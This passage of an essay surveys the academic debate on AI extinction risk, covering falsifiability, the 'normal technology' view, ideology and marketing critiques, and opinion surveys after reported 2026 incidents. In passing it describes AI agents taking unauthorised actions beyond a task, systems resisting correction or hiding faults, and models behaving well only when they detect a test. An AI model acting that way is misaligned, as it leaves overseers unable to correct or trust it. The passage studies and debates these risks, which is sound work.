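### Claims that nobody can test

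Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected in 2026 that claims about AI catastrophe cannot be falsified, meaning no observation could show them to be wrong. This is true of the claim that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Every year without a catastrophe is compatible with it, and nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true.

Loose language makes the problem worse. Swoboda and colleagues complain that people on both sides use words such as "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them. Bengio seems to treat them as synonyms in one article, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, mixed several such terms when he criticised the focus on these risks. The prediction is too easy to confirm if an expensive cyberattack counts as the predicted catastrophe, but nobody can check it in time if only extinction counts.

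A worried researcher can answer Khlaaf by making narrower claims, such as that AI agents will take unauthorised actions to finish a task more often as they become more capable. That prediction would be wrong if the rate of such actions on a fixed set of tests fell from 5% to 1% over three generations of models. Sceptics also have to make narrower predictions if they want their view tested, because only a catastrophe could disprove the claim that people will always keep advanced AI under control.

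The objection becomes stronger if she explains away every reassuring result. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so she could say they behaved well only because they detected the test. This may sometimes be true, but if she says it after every good result and has no way to check it, nothing could change her mind.

Falsifiability is a rule about method, so the test for stigma is whether people apply it evenly. One respondent to the UCL survey feared "massive unemployment" because AI might replace office jobs entirely. Like warnings about loss of control, this is a forecast about the effects of future systems. A reviewer who accepts a speculative paper about unemployment but rejects an equally speculative one about loss of control is objecting to something other than speculation.

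### A normal technology

In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that an invention changes the world only after people have turned it into useful products and organisations have learned to work with them. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to change the layout of their buildings and the way people worked. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to find its faults while the stakes are still fairly low.

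Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An intelligent system can affect only what it has access to, and engineers already know how to restrict access, monitor behaviour and shut a system down when something goes wrong. They therefore put less weight on giving AI the right goals and more on the safeguards around it.

Others make the related argument that people would have several chances to intervene before a system became dangerous, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Those who worry about extinction reply that a system with a bad goal has a reason to resist correction, and that a capable one might hide the fault until it was too late to correct. The dispute is then partly about how well people could see what such a system was doing.

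The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the argument about slow adoption, because it happened during a test and did not depend on how quickly hospitals or banks were adopting AI. But it fits the argument about safeguards fairly well if LeCun is right about isolation.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because researchers mostly worried about what people do with AI. The 51% who thought AGI was inevitable fit that interpretation less well, though some of them may also expect AGI to be a normal technology. O'Donovan's team also cites a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who hold that view have a plain reason to think extinction is a distant problem.

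Nothing in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay depends on who gives the warning, so they would have the same disagreement with Hinton as with an anonymous LessWrong user. Future events could also show which side is right. If AI systems took over most AI research and progress then became several times faster within a year or two, they would have been wrong about at least part of the argument.

### Interests and ideologies

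Timnit Gebru has a different objection, about the people who give the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues report that she sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. They also summarise a post by the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks companies use the subject to look responsible and so escape pressure over the harm they are doing now.

A company could gain by warning of the danger, but it could also gain by denying it. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he expressed scepticism about speculative predictions of what AI might do, and Meta had commercial reasons to oppose strict rules. A reader who discounts Altman's warnings because he runs OpenAI should therefore discount Clegg's reassurance too, and would then have to judge the arguments without relying on either man.

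Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued more broadly in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that the race to build AGI grew out of a bundle of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They called the bundle TESCREAL, an acronym of the seven ideologies' names, and traced it back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. In their view, the people who promise utopia through AGI and the people who fear extinction from it belong largely to the same tradition.

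This history may help to explain why rich donors chose to fund work on AGI, and it is a fair reason to ask whose future they have in mind. But it cannot settle whether a capable system with a bad objective would be dangerous, just as astronomy's debt to astrologers does not make its predictions of eclipses wrong.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not rely on the history. Engineers test a bridge for the loads it is meant to carry. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. Many alignment researchers would agree that nobody knows how to show that a general system is safe, even though the two groups have a low opinion of each other.

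The argument from ideology is the most likely to turn into stigma by association. A critic who would accept a paper from Bengio but reject the same paper from Yudkowsky is judging the author. The association could also harm people's careers or lead them to hide their ties. A doctoral student who expects her department to connect a grant with eugenics might leave it off her CV or turn it down. Nobody seems to have counted such cases.

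### From science fiction to marketing

In 2015 critics often dismissed talk of extinction as science fiction, but by 2026 a common suspicion was that it was marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He evidently expected some readers to suspect marketing, because he added "This is not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

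Business Today summarises an MIT Technology Review analysis of the same suspicion. Companies have a reason to present AI as world-changing, but warning that your own product could cause a catastrophe is not an obvious way to sell it. This only partly answers the suspicion, because a warning can also make the product sound powerful, as Meyer suspected of the 2023 statement.

If executives exaggerate the danger for publicity, as some suspect, they should sound more afraid in public than in private. Coxon says he saw executives at OpenAI and Anthropic do the opposite, choosing their words to "sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private. He is a single witness who left in protest, and executives may also be guarded in public because they don't want to alarm customers. But if he is right, their public warnings understate what they believe.

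A warning looks childish when people associate it with science fiction and insincere when they associate it with marketing. An academic who suspects marketing could therefore distrust everything Anthropic says about extinction and still think a university should study loss of control. That suspicion would do more harm to academic work that companies fund, including some of the Alignment Project's grants.

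Many researchers distrust the industry. Most respondents in the UCL survey thought it has too much influence over AI research priorities, and more named hype than existential risk as their main worry. Companies also exaggerate how useful their products are, so these respondents do not necessarily all regard talk of extinction as hype. Van Erven, however, called vague claims about extinction "hyped-up notions" and a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems.

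The new suspicion seems to have joined the older ones without replacing them. The Scientific American article contains complaints about both hype and effective altruism, and in 2026 LeCun criticised effective altruists and told people not to listen to chief executives. An experimenter could compare the two suspicions by adding a paper by an author from an AI company to the warehouse robot study. If readers marked down the company's paper for mentioning extinction, but not a professor's, they might be treating the company's warning as marketing.

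### After the attacks of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in late July 2026, and other companies soon reported similar incidents. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. The disclosures brought their fears to a much wider public.

Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* attributes the change to better evidence, because earlier debates were often about hypothetical systems and these incidents involved existing ones. Amodei wrote in September that slowing AI development had made little sense to him in 2023, when models could not act coherently on their own for long, but that he now thought the situation was "totally different".

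The attacks should matter to academics because some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 said they would need to see examples in current systems before working on alignment. Researchers who doubted that agents would go well beyond their assigned task now have a reason to reconsider, but those who think that better isolation will solve the problem, or that present methods will never lead to human-level AI, have less reason to. The contributors to MIT Technology Review still disagreed after the attacks. According to Business Today, one saw no realistic way for AI with anything like present capabilities to kill everyone, while another said that some possibilities people had dismissed as speculative now looked more plausible.

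The large surveys are too old to show clearly whether academics in general changed their minds. The UCL team finished its survey in July 2024, and AI Impacts collected its latest answers that December. It published them in September 2026, during the public alarm, so readers could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to the attacks.

The news site Cybernews polled researchers afterwards, but only 103 of them, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, against 29.1% who expected it to be bad. *AI researchers sound alarm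 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, adds that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

In December 2024 only 34% of AI Impacts' respondents had preferred slower progress, and another 34% had preferred faster. The attacks may not explain the difference, because the two surveys asked different questions. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and an online poll by a news site may attract people with strong opinions.

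*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) opens by stating that the question of extinction has moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. The researchers put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models, and the median answer was 10%, the same as the human median in 2024. The models were trained on human writing that includes many discussions of the risk, so their answers are not an independent opinion. The paper's opening sentence is also weak evidence about academia, since researchers like to present their subject as important, but these researchers evidently felt no need to apologise for theirs.

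AI Impacts could learn much more by repeating its survey, ideally with the same people. With about 1,500 respondents each time, it could reliably detect a change of around five percentage points in the share who put the risk at 10% or more. If that share rose from 51% to 60%, the attacks and the rapid progress in AI during the same two years would both be likely causes. AI Impacts could ask respondents which of these had changed their minds. It could also ask the UCL team's open question, because a researcher who raises her estimate from 5% to 15% may still worry most about misuse.
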